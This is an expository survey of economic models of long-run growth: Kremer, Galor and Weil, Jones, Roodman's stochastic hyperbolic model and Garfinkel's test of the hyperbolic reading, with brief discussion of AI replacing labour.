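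In Galor and Weil's model, the take-off results from an acceleration that had been under way for millennia, but it still looks like a break. Population and technology grow slightly faster with each generation, while schooling and income hardly move until the threshold and then rise together. Galor and Weil did not put numbers on the model, so it gives no date for the threshold. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that schooling is more valuable when technology changes faster. They acknowledge that if its value depended on the level of technology instead, the take-off would come eventually even with a constant population, and Kremer's loop would not be needed.

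English schooling fits the story reasonably well. People born between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in the mid-1850s 5.2, and those born around 1900 9.1. Schooling had more than doubled by the time births began to fall. Better evidence for Schultz's argument comes from India, where Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the new crop varieties of the green revolution raised the return to schooling and that enrolment rose in response. Neither finding shows that schooling caused the fall in births.

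### Rewards for inventors

Charles Jones built a model that he could fit to the population record. The working paper dates from 1999 and the published version from 2001. New ideas come from

new ideas per period = δ · (π · L)^λ · A^φ

where L is the amount of labour people supply, π is the share of it that goes into looking for ideas, and δ is a constant. In equilibrium π is also the share of output that pays inventors, and Jones uses it to represent property rights in a broad sense, including patents, prizes and royal patronage. He set λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5. In the notation of Kremer's model, b is 1 − φ, so with a land share of one third the scale elasticity λ − bθ is about 0.58. Growth accelerates, but less steeply than in Kremer's simple model.

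People in the model also choose how many children to have. As wages rise from a very low level, people can afford more children. At higher wages, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, so births fall. Mortality declines steadily as consumption rises.

Jones first ran the model with π fixed at 0.5%. It produced thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, though it consistently overestimated population. Something like an industrial revolution is therefore inevitable in this model, at least with these parameter values, and continues the earlier acceleration.

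He then asked what value π must have had in each period for the model to match the population record exactly. The table breaks down the resulting increase in ideas, with every column set to 1 for the first period.

| Period | Property rights | Population | Past knowledge | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 10,000 BCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
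| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 26.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1 to 1000 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500 to 1900 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 244.7 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

People in the twentieth century had about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people before 10,000 BCE. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to a larger population, a factor of 4 to past knowledge that made new ideas easier to find, and a factor of 245 to property rights. Together these amount to about 17 doublings, of which 8 come from property rights, 7 from population and 2 from past knowledge. Property rights and population had contributed equally until 1900. Property rights became the larger contributor in the twentieth century, when π, Jones's measure of them, rose from 0.4% to 5%. When Jones kept π at its nineteenth-century value, the take-off came more than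 300 years later.

Jones had no data on what inventors earned, so he calculated π from population figures. It therefore includes any increase in population that the rest of the model can't explain, and the 245 is not a measurement of property rights. He also had to assume the twentieth-century value of 5%, which mainly sets the level of the whole series. The rise from one century to the next comes from the population data.

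The size of the factor depends heavily on the starting point, where the data are worst. If we measure from the second row of the table instead of the first, the contribution of property rights falls from 245 to 70, while the contribution of population hardly changes. The first row depends on how fast a population of a few million grew over 15,000 years, which nobody knows.

The twentieth-century jump in π may be partly an artifact of how mortality is modeled. In the model, mortality falls only when people consume more, but Galor and Weil point out that poor countries have imported medical technology and that their populations have grown much faster than Europe's ever did. Vaccines that save lives at a given income would make population grow faster than the model predicts, and the calculation would attribute the extra growth to higher payments to inventors. Some of the rise in π is probably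 real, since there were few professional researchers before 1900, but how much is unclear. The published abstract is slightly more cautious than the working paper's, adding "arguably" to the claim that the rise in payments to inventors was "the single most important factor" in the transition.

### Evidence that could separate the models

The models disagree most clearly about the centuries before factories. In Hansen and Prescott's model, population growth is constant until production starts to shift away from land, while in the other two models growth was already speeding up. World population growth more than tripled after 1500, and English productivity probably began to rise around 1600, well before steam power. Both count against an abrupt change at the end of the eighteenth century. But they are not decisive, because American crops explain some of the population growth, and Bouscasse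 and colleagues allowed land's importance to change only after 1760, so their estimates could not have shown an earlier shift.

Records of what inventors received from patents, prizes and salaries would test Jones's account. If these payments rose much less than π did, something else must explain the twentieth century. The order of events would test Galor and Weil's account, in which the extra pay for educated workers should have risen when progress sped up and before births fell. Other theories attribute smaller families to higher income, better wages for women or a decline in what children give their parents, and each implies a different order. All three models might be partly right, since a growing population could have produced the ideas that made a land-free technology profitable.

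### What the demographic transition did to the feedback loop

In a Malthusian economy, more output led to more people, and more people had more ideas. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population. In Kremer's model, with λ and b both equal to 1 and a land share of one third, a 10% improvement in technology before the transition eventually raised the population by 33%. That improvement also made further progress 10% harder, but with a third more people looking for ideas, progress was still 21% faster. After the transition, the same improvement adds no people, so progress slows by 9%.

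A hyperbola fitted to the centuries before 1960 depends on this link still working, so extending it into the future makes little sense unless something else turns output into more research. Countries can do this for a time by moving more workers into research and keeping children in school for longer, but neither can go on indefinitely.

The models make different predictions about growth once population stops growing. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth continues as before, because technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of what people do. In Galor and Weil's, a constant and well-educated population can keep technology growing at a constant rate, but progress slows if the population shrinks. In Jones's, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero, although income keeps rising. A forecaster who expects 2% growth to continue with a shrinking population is therefore relying on something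 like Hansen and Prescott's model. Modern evidence that ideas are getting harder to find favours Jones's model.

However, the link broke earlier than he expected. In his simulation, world population growth peaks in 2025 and the population levels off at more than 25 billion around 2100. The actual growth rate peaked in 1968, and there are about 8.3 billion people today, leaving far fewer potential inventors for the coming century than in his simulation.

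### Replacing land, then replacing labour

The demographic transition also made labour, rather than land, the scarce input. Labour was plentiful when more output led to more people, but extra output now goes into machines and buildings instead of larger families, so labour does not grow with the economy. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, AI could free the economy from its dependence on labour much as coal freed it from its dependence on land.

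The historical half of the argument relies on Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for England, especially their estimate that land became less important after 1760. According to the post, cities and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but scarce land held them back until coal and steam removed that limit. The post also cites Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke, who found that being close to a coalfield made European cities grow faster, but only after 1750.

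The claim that this substitution alone would have been enough for the take-off is harder to accept. England's population grew by about 1% a year between 1740 and 1860. At that rate, the fall in θ from 0.54 to 0.29 adds 0.25 percentage points to annual income growth. Technological progress sped up by about 0.3 points over the same period, so the two look about equally important. This calculation understates the effect of substitution because it omits the extra investment that became worthwhile once land was less of a limit. Even so, steam power had to be invented and improved before anyone could substitute coal for land, which is the point of Hansen and Prescott's model.

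"Explosive" is also a strong word for British growth in this period. Output grew by about 2% a year between 1820 and 1870, if hours per person stayed the same. That was very fast by earlier standards, but people who forecast explosive growth from AI usually mean 30% a year or more.

The same logic applies to labour. With the factory weights above, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32%, because the number of workers stays the same. If labour's weight fell from 0.6 to 0.1, doubling the machines would raise output by 87%, and if production needed no labour at all, output would double too. The economy could then grow as fast as it could build machines. Economists have worked out this possibility in detail in formal models of AI replacing labour. Labour has a larger weight than land had in Hansen and Prescott's farms, so there is more to gain from replacing it. The number of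 machines can also grow faster than the number of people, which at best doubles every few decades.

Labour may be much harder to replace than land was. Preindustrial economies used land mainly to grow food, fodder and fuel, and coal could take over a large part of that, but people do an enormous variety of work. If AI took over most of it, spending could shift to the rest, such as health care, on which people spend more as they get richer, and labour would still limit growth. Easy substitution can also remove the pressure to innovate. In *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) model the change from wood to coal and find that an industrial revolution is not inevitable if the goods made with the two fuels are easy enough to substitute. In a later version, *Necessity is the mother of invention*, they find that easier substitution, more plentiful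 wood or slower population growth would each have delayed the Industrial Revolution considerably.

There is little sign of such a change so far. The post acknowledges that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, whereas land's importance fell substantially during the Industrial Revolution. This is weaker evidence against the analogy than it seems, because in Hansen and Prescott's model land receives exactly 30% of income until factories become profitable. A stable share therefore doesn't show whether a change is coming.

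The post therefore recommends looking at the labour share across the AI sector and its supply chain. Suppose customers pay $100 for an AI service. The company that runs it might spend only $10 on its own staff, but if another $40 goes to the wages of chip designers, factory technicians, construction crews and power-plant workers, the labour share of the whole supply chain is 50%. Such a sector would need many more workers as it grew. If the share were close to zero, the sector could grow with almost no additional workers, and if the sector also made up most of the economy, the number of workers would no longer limit growth.

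According to the post, nobody has seriously tried to estimate this share or how it is changing. An estimate should be possible, because the wages are being paid now and researchers could study chip design, chip manufacturing, data-centre construction and electricity separately. But a low share would not show how fast growth would be. AI could replace workers and still be so expensive to build that growth hardly sped up, though the post describes this as very unlikely. New data centres and power plants also take time to build. The post describes its argument as compatible with both *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an economy of robots grows rapidly, and the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will replace labour slowly and with difficulty.

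## Roodman's random-growth model of world output

World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, but world output kept growing fast because people were getting richer. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what we would expect if all we knew about the economy was its output since 10,000 BCE. He wrote his paper in June 2020 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026.

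Roodman wanted an outside view of changes in the growth rate, meaning a forecast based on how often similar changes have happened before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished this from an inside view, which is based on the details of the case. On an inside view, world growth should settle at 2.5% or less, because population growth is slowing and income in the leading countries rises by a little under 2% a year.

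### A growth rate that rises with output

He started from the equation behind the 1960 doomsday curve and applied it to world output, Y:

growth of Y = s · Y^B

B is the scale elasticity and s sets the overall pace. If B is positive, output becomes infinite at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

Suppose B is 0.55. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32, and the endless series adds up to about 315 years. If B is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the total is about 1,500 years. At any moment, the number of years left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate.

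### How the shocks work

Output also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to its size, and Roodman objected that Kremer's regression ignores how these shocks affect later growth. If a plague cuts output by 20% and B is 0.55, the growth rate drops by about 12%, so the economy falls further and further behind the path it would have followed. An invention that arrives early has the opposite effect.

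Roodman therefore put the shocks inside the growth process. In each instant, output changes by

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s is the accelerating growth from the first equation. The term with δ allows for a steady loss (or gain) that does not depend on scale, such as know-how that people forget. In the last term, dW is a tiny random push, as likely to be up as down, and σ determines its size. Growth continues from the level of output each push leaves, so every push affects all later growth.

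Roodman chose the random term so that his equation would have an exact solution, which most equations of this kind lack. If one tracks X = Y^(−B) instead of Y, infinite output corresponds to X = 0, and X follows a process that William Feller solved in 1951. The solution gives the probability distribution of output at any later date, given its level today. It works for a gap of 5,000 years as well as for one of nine, which matters because the historical figures are unevenly spaced.

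He could then calculate how probable each figure in the record was, given the one before it, and search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole record most probable. If that probability drops sharply as B moves away from its best-fitting value, the estimate of B is precise and its standard error is small. Unlike Kremer's, these standard errors account for how shocks build up over time.

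Roodman tested his method on simulated histories for which he knew the true B. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. The test favours his method because he simulated the histories with his own model.

### The data

Roodman obtained world output by multiplying population by income per person. His early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones. For income, he used Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income moved in step with population. The resulting series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

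Roodman rejected DeLong's method of inferring early incomes from population growth. DeLong had measured the relationship between the two while the Malthusian economy was breaking down, and that relationship may not hold for the millennia when the Malthusian economy was intact. Roodman also left out DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods, because goods had improved before 1800 too. But Roodman's own assumption fails during plagues. Income per person in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

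To allow for poor early data, Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, based on HYDE's error ranges. This reduces their influence but can't correct a bias they share. He also preferred one figure per decade after 1950, because annual booms and slumps that soon reverse could make growth seem less responsive to scale than it is.

### The estimates

With these choices, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. If the fitted equation is right, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. The equation is far more likely than that to be wrong, so 10^−69 is not a realistic estimate of the probability that the world avoids an explosion.

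The table shows how the results change with the data. Standard errors are in brackets where Roodman reports them.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| The same, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| World output from 1,000,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
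| The same, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Preferred data, early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

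In the rows with lowered and raised figures, Roodman divided or multiplied the oldest estimates by 2.7 and changed later ones by less. The date moved by only a few years, which is reassuring about errors that run in one direction. But this doesn't test whether the ancient figures show the right pattern of growth over time, which Roodman later discussed with Ben Garfinkel.

Recent data affect the date more. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date of the explosion from 2031 to 2047. The version based on DeLong's series has already failed, since 2022 passed without an explosion.

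Roodman's estimate of B for population is well below Kremer's estimates of 0.91 to 1.43, partly because Roodman's data run to 2019 and include the long fall in birth rates.

Roodman's results for output per person are less useful. He chose France to represent the technological frontier because it was near the frontier in Roman and modern times and has unusually long records. Income per person hardly changed for millennia and then rose quickly, but his one-variable equation leaves out the population growth that held income down. When he started the simulations from the oldest figures, the median date for the explosion was before 6600 BCE, for France and for the world.

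When the series starts a million years ago and uses annual data for the modern period, the fitted model gives a 98% chance that output never takes off. Roodman sees two possible explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, in which case only the lucky histories have people to write about them. Or the model may leave out too much, including the arrival of language. The second explanation seems more likely, and it is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

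Roodman also tested the model against exponential growth at one constant rate for twelve thousand years, which the data clearly reject. Hardly anyone defends that alternative, though, and the test does not show whether a smooth acceleration fits better than Hanson's sequence of growth modes.

### The Industrial Revolution and the years since 1950

To test whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older pattern, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates, each time using all the data up to the previous data point. Output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but at a low percentile at each of the four dates since 1990.

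If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile anywhere among the 14 dates tested would be about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This supports the view that industry was a new growth mode, even though the model assumes it was not.

The next table compares actual growth with the rate that the preferred estimates imply at the start of each period, both with continuous compounding.

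| Period | Growth implied at the start | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 1990 to 2010 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
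| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth was slower than the equation implies until 1700, faster from 1700 to 1990, and has been slower again since. At 2019 output, the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. The median explosion date of 2047 therefore requires the growth rate to double almost immediately. If B stays at 0.55 but growth starts from the actual 3.5%, the explosion comes around 2070.

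The random term makes the recent slowdown look less unusual than it should. To get an exact solution, Roodman had to let B also determine how the shocks grow with output, and he warns that this may misstate how random history was. His preferred estimates imply shocks with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points a year at the 1500 level of output and 10 points at the 2019 level, yet annual world growth stayed between −1% and 6% from 2001 to 2019. Shocks as large as the model's can explain three decades of slow growth as bad luck, so the slowdown is weaker evidence against the model than it would be if the shocks were a realistic size.

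### Why standard models give steady growth

Most economists would object to the equation even before checking how well it fits the data, because their growth models settle at a constant rate. Roodman answers that these models give steady growth only because economists assume it. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, people build capital out of what the economy produces, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so capital alone can't drive growth for long, and the economy ends up growing at a pace set by those two rates.

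The result changes if output also feeds back into labour and technology. Roodman gives an example with labour, capital, skills and technology, each starting at 1 unit and together producing 1 unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and 49-fold in the third. If technology stayed at 1, output would only double each generation.

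In such a system, growth stays constant only if the returns to all the inputs balance exactly, and a small deviation leads to acceleration or decline. Growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find. In the economy Roodman simulates, growth can accelerate unless a 1% improvement in technology makes a given research budget at least 9% less productive. He calculates from Bloom and colleagues' American data that the actual figure is about 3%.

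This argument depends on population responding to output, which it no longer does in the old way. If population growth is instead independent of output and the other values in Roodman's example stay the same, the threshold in his condition for instability falls from 9% to about 1.6%. The American figure of 3% is then above the threshold instead of below it, and growth can be steady. The demographic transition could therefore have turned an accelerating economy into a stable one, even if the returns do not balance exactly.

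### Two centuries of steady growth

The best evidence against extrapolating the curve is that income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman accepts this but doubts that the steady growth will last, because he knows of no simple theory that explains it. He thinks the most plausible source of steady growth is a steadily growing population that produces ideas at a steadily growing rate. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth hardly changed. He therefore can't rule out that the steady period is a temporary deviation from a longer acceleration, or a step towards slower growth.

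His reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of people looking for ideas can grow much faster than the population. Coefficient Giving's report on explosive growth notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while growth in income per person stayed constant, as one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find. The American figures are also a problem for Roodman. If growth in income per person was steady while population growth fell by about two percentage points, growth in total American output, which his equation describes, must have slowed.

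Coefficient Giving gives some weight to both trends, with more on recent growth for the near future and more on the long acceleration for later in the century. In Roodman's data, annual world growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% before 1950. These dates are rough, but more than a century has passed without another tenfold rise, which is long for this pattern.

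### From explosion to collapse

Output can't become infinite, because new methods take time to spread and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy. Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will matter later, much as the equations of classical physics fail near the speed of light. Even with delays in spreading new methods, output could still become enormous.

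He also simulated an economy that depletes its natural resources. The stock of resources starts out plentiful and renews by 0.1% a year, but each unit of output uses some of it. At first the renewal helps, and the economy takes off about a thousand years earlier than without it. Then output grows so fast that depletion overwhelms renewal. Because nothing can be produced without resources, output falls to almost zero.

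The simulation assumes that nobody conserves a resource as it becomes scarce or switches to another, and Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic. He uses it to show that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity, so the impossibility of infinite output is not a good enough reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

A small difference in starting conditions can also decide the outcome. In two of Roodman's simulations without depletion, population starts at 1, while technology, capital and skills start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy explodes around 1800, while the second declines indefinitely.

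Roodman therefore takes his results as a warning that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and he does not offer 2047 as a forecast. The forum post *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* advises against using the model to predict transformative AI, roughly AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, because other methods use more of the relevant information. But it presents the model as a good answer to the claim that such a change would be inconsistent with history. This seems right, since the growth rate has risen at least tenfold before, and that answer doesn't need an exact date or a smooth curve.

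The historical evidence for accelerating growth is stronger than the evidence for collapse. Growth has sped up over time, even if the equation describes the timing badly. The record includes plagues and fallen empires but no lasting worldwide collapse. Roodman's preferred estimate of the steady loss, δ, is 0.003% a year with a standard error of 0.013%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The collapse appears only in a simulation whose depletion rate he did not estimate from data.

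## Garfinkel's test of the hyperbolic reading

Roodman tested his accelerating curve against growth at one constant rate since 10,000 BCE, an alternative that few people defend. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel considered a more plausible alternative to millennia of acceleration, in which the growth rate changed only once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

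Garfinkel's first possibility, the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, is that the growth rate of total output rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer had made the same claim about population. If the hypothesis is true, the Industrial Revolution continued an old trend and needs no special explanation. The second possibility is a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback loop began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one over a few hundred years. Garfinkel thinks growth before the transition was more likely irregular than steady, with a low ceiling on its rate.

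Both accounts allow for the rise in growth after 1500, so Garfinkel looked mainly at earlier evidence and found very little support for a long acceleration. He did not claim that the data support a phase transition much better, because he thinks we know little about how fast the premodern economy grew.

### Kremer's figures before 400 BCE

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover 9,600 of the roughly 12,000 years since farming began. More records survive from later centuries, but population estimates still vary widely. According to Book and Sword, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

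Garfinkel also took the figures at face value and tested what growth pattern they fit. He used an equation of the same form as Roodman's, with population in place of output, and added one figure at a time from 10,000 BCE. The scale elasticity B is zero for exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires it to be one. Garfinkel's estimate of B was significantly below one, and it was not significantly above zero until he included data from about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

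When he instead gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning. In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.0045% a year in that interval, by 0.034% just after 5000 BCE and by 0.06% between 1 and 1500. Comparing the 1–1500 rate with the earliest one gives a B of about 0.7, but comparing it with the rate just after 5000 BCE gives about 0.2. This suggests that population growth sped up once, when farming began, and then changed little for several thousand years.

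Kremer's estimate of B was close to one because his data include the modern period. Garfinkel points out that a single lasting increase in the growth rate is enough to make B positive. Suppose population grew by 0.1% a year when it was around 200 million and by 0.8% when it was around 1.6 billion, with no acceleration within either era. Growth would be eight times as fast at eight times the population, so a line through the two eras would give a B of exactly one.

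### If more people were alive in the year 1

The apparent acceleration before 1500 also depends heavily on one uncertain number, the population in the year 1. The table changes only that number and uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.04% | 0.06% |
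| 231 million | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 255 million | 0.04% | 0.03% |

If the population in the year 1 was 170 million, as Kremer estimates, growth speeds up by about half after that year, but if it was 255 million, growth slows down. The acceleration disappears at 231 million, which is 36% above Kremer's figure. An error of that size is well within HYDE's margin of error for that year, which is about 75%.

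The end date matters as well. Population grew from 255 million in the year 1 to 720 million in 1750, or 0.06% a year, again faster than before. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the essay with Garfinkel in its comments, made a similar calculation. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have increased it 13,000-fold. In Kremer's figures it increased about 40-fold, and even very large errors could not explain the difference. Christiano concludes that anyone who believes in a single modern break has to start it by about 1500, well before most accounts place the Industrial Revolution.

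### Population curves from radiocarbon dates

Garfinkel hoped that archaeology could provide evidence that does not depend on historians' guesses. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, and after they die, half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years. A laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, a seed or a bone by measuring how much carbon-14 is left. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so researchers convert this age into calendar years with a calibration curve, based on tree rings and other material of known date. For each sample they get a range of possible dates, some more probable than others. They then add up the probabilities for each date across all samples from a region. If more people leave more hearths and rubbish behind, the total should rise and fall with population.

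The resulting curve shows relative population, not how many people there were, and several biases can distort it.

The most obvious problem is that old deposits disappear. If floods and erosion destroyed 0.02% of surviving deposits each year, only 37% of the material would remain after 5,000 years, and a constant population would seem to have grown by 0.02% a year. That is about half the growth rate in Kremer's figures before the year 1. Researchers correct for such losses, but they have to estimate the rate of loss.

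Choices about what to date also affect the number of radiocarbon dates. One well-funded excavation can produce dozens of dates from a small settlement. For periods with coins or written records, archaeologists have less need of radiocarbon, so a growing population can seem to shrink. The calibration curve is also uneven and can bunch dates together, creating peaks unrelated to population. Small samples make this worse. For South America, researchers compiled 5,464 dates from 1,147 sites, or about one date for every two years across the continent. They used no dates from the last two thousand years or so, so this dataset could not show whether growth sped up after the year 1.

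Most of the published curves that Garfinkel examined show large, concentrated bursts of population growth, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed roughly flat or declined. Over the few thousand years around a burst, population grew on average about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from 1 to 1500. This looks more like a series of jumps than steady acceleration. But Garfinkel relied on graphs and summary statistics from papers with other aims, and did no statistical analysis of his own.

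Christiano trusted the radiocarbon curves least for periods when people were changing how they lived. Farmers build, burn and throw away different things from foragers, so debris per person may jump when farming begins even if population does not. He also noticed that the bursts came at different times and that each graph seemed to need its own explanation. When he simulated smooth acceleration with random shocks, individual runs looked much like these curves. Garfinkel was not sure how archaeologists had defined intensive farming, and accepted that they might sometimes have dated its start by the growth it was supposed to explain. He put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three.

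Regional bursts are also compatible with a smooth world total if they happen at different times. They are more of a problem for the theory that each region's population drove its own progress, because under that theory growth should not have stopped for thousands of years after a burst.

Later work mostly supports the picture of uneven growth. A master's student who had worked with Garfinkel tested Kremer's model on radiocarbon data and found a few jumps, long stagnation and no clear link between population and growth until the past few hundred years. In China, population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. The student warned that he had rushed much of the work. Researchers using a newer method studied the dry belt across South America and found rapid early growth of about 4% per generation, a slight decline from around 10,800 to 7,000 years ago, then growth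 of about 0.6% per generation until 2,500 years ago. With generations of 25 to 30 years, the last rate is about 0.02% a year.

These later results also have limits. Simulations of hunter-gatherer populations suggest that archaeological records are too coarse to reveal rapid short-term growth, so a long period that looks calm could have contained repeated booms and crashes. Genetic data can also mislead. As a commenter explained to Garfinkel, they measure "effective" population size, which can fall when one group replaces another even if the total population is rising.

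### China's population record

China has a longer written record than most places because its governments counted households for taxation. Christiano thought the Chinese series was the only dataset in Garfinkel's review that might count as evidence on its own.

The estimates contain large surges and reversals. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. This growth of about 0.35% a year was several times the world average for the period, but it did not last. Population more than doubled again in the eighteenth century, which Garfinkel attributes mainly to expanding trade and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He cites estimates by the economic historian Liu Ti that income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 and that industry shrank by half. Growth in total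 output at the time therefore did not indicate that an industrial revolution was approaching.

Christiano replied that a smooth acceleration also fits the Chinese series if one averages over long periods and allows for realistic shocks. He expected a formal comparison to favour Roodman's equation over separate growth rates, but did not carry one out. The surges make it hard to identify any trend, whether flat or rising. The population figures can also be poor. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

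### When ideas get harder to find

Garfinkel also questioned whether Kremer's model predicts hyperbolic growth at all. He found that it may not if one uses more recent data to estimate b, the parameter for how much harder progress becomes.

The best-known modern estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which divides the growth rate of technology by the amount of research behind it. American research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, yet technology was not advancing any faster. The growth produced by a given amount of research had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. The computer industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of chips as in the early 1970s.

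These figures are the basis for the American b of about 3.1. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, stresses that a b that high need not mean stagnation, because research effort can grow too. In a Malthusian economy, the extra researchers come from population growth, and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than bθ, where θ is land's share of income. With λ at 1 and b at about 3, θ has to be below about a third.

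The next table shows the scale elasticity, 1 − bθ, for Kremer's b of 0.6 and for the modern American estimate, with λ = 1 in both cases.

| Land share | Elasticity if b is 0.6 | Elasticity if b is 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| 0.54 | 0.68 | −0.67 |

With Kremer's b, growth accelerates for any of these land shares. With the modern value, whether growth accelerates depends on the land share, which economic historians cannot measure precisely. The last row uses the share that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England before 1760. At that share, doubling the population would cut its growth rate by 37%.

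The two values of b differ so much largely because they are based on different measures of research effort. Kremer compared technological progress with population, which he assumed was growing by 1% a year. Bloom and his co-authors used research spending, adjusted for wages, which grew by more than 4% a year as the economy devoted more resources to research. If more effort produced the same progress, each further improvement must have been harder.

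The modern value of b may not apply to ancient farmers, who probably improved their methods mostly by trying things out while they worked. Even among modern industries, b varies enormously. Chips improved so fast that the same method gives them a b of only about 0.2. The estimates show that hyperbolic growth does not follow automatically from Kremer's feedback loop, though the loop may still have been strong enough to produce it before 1500.

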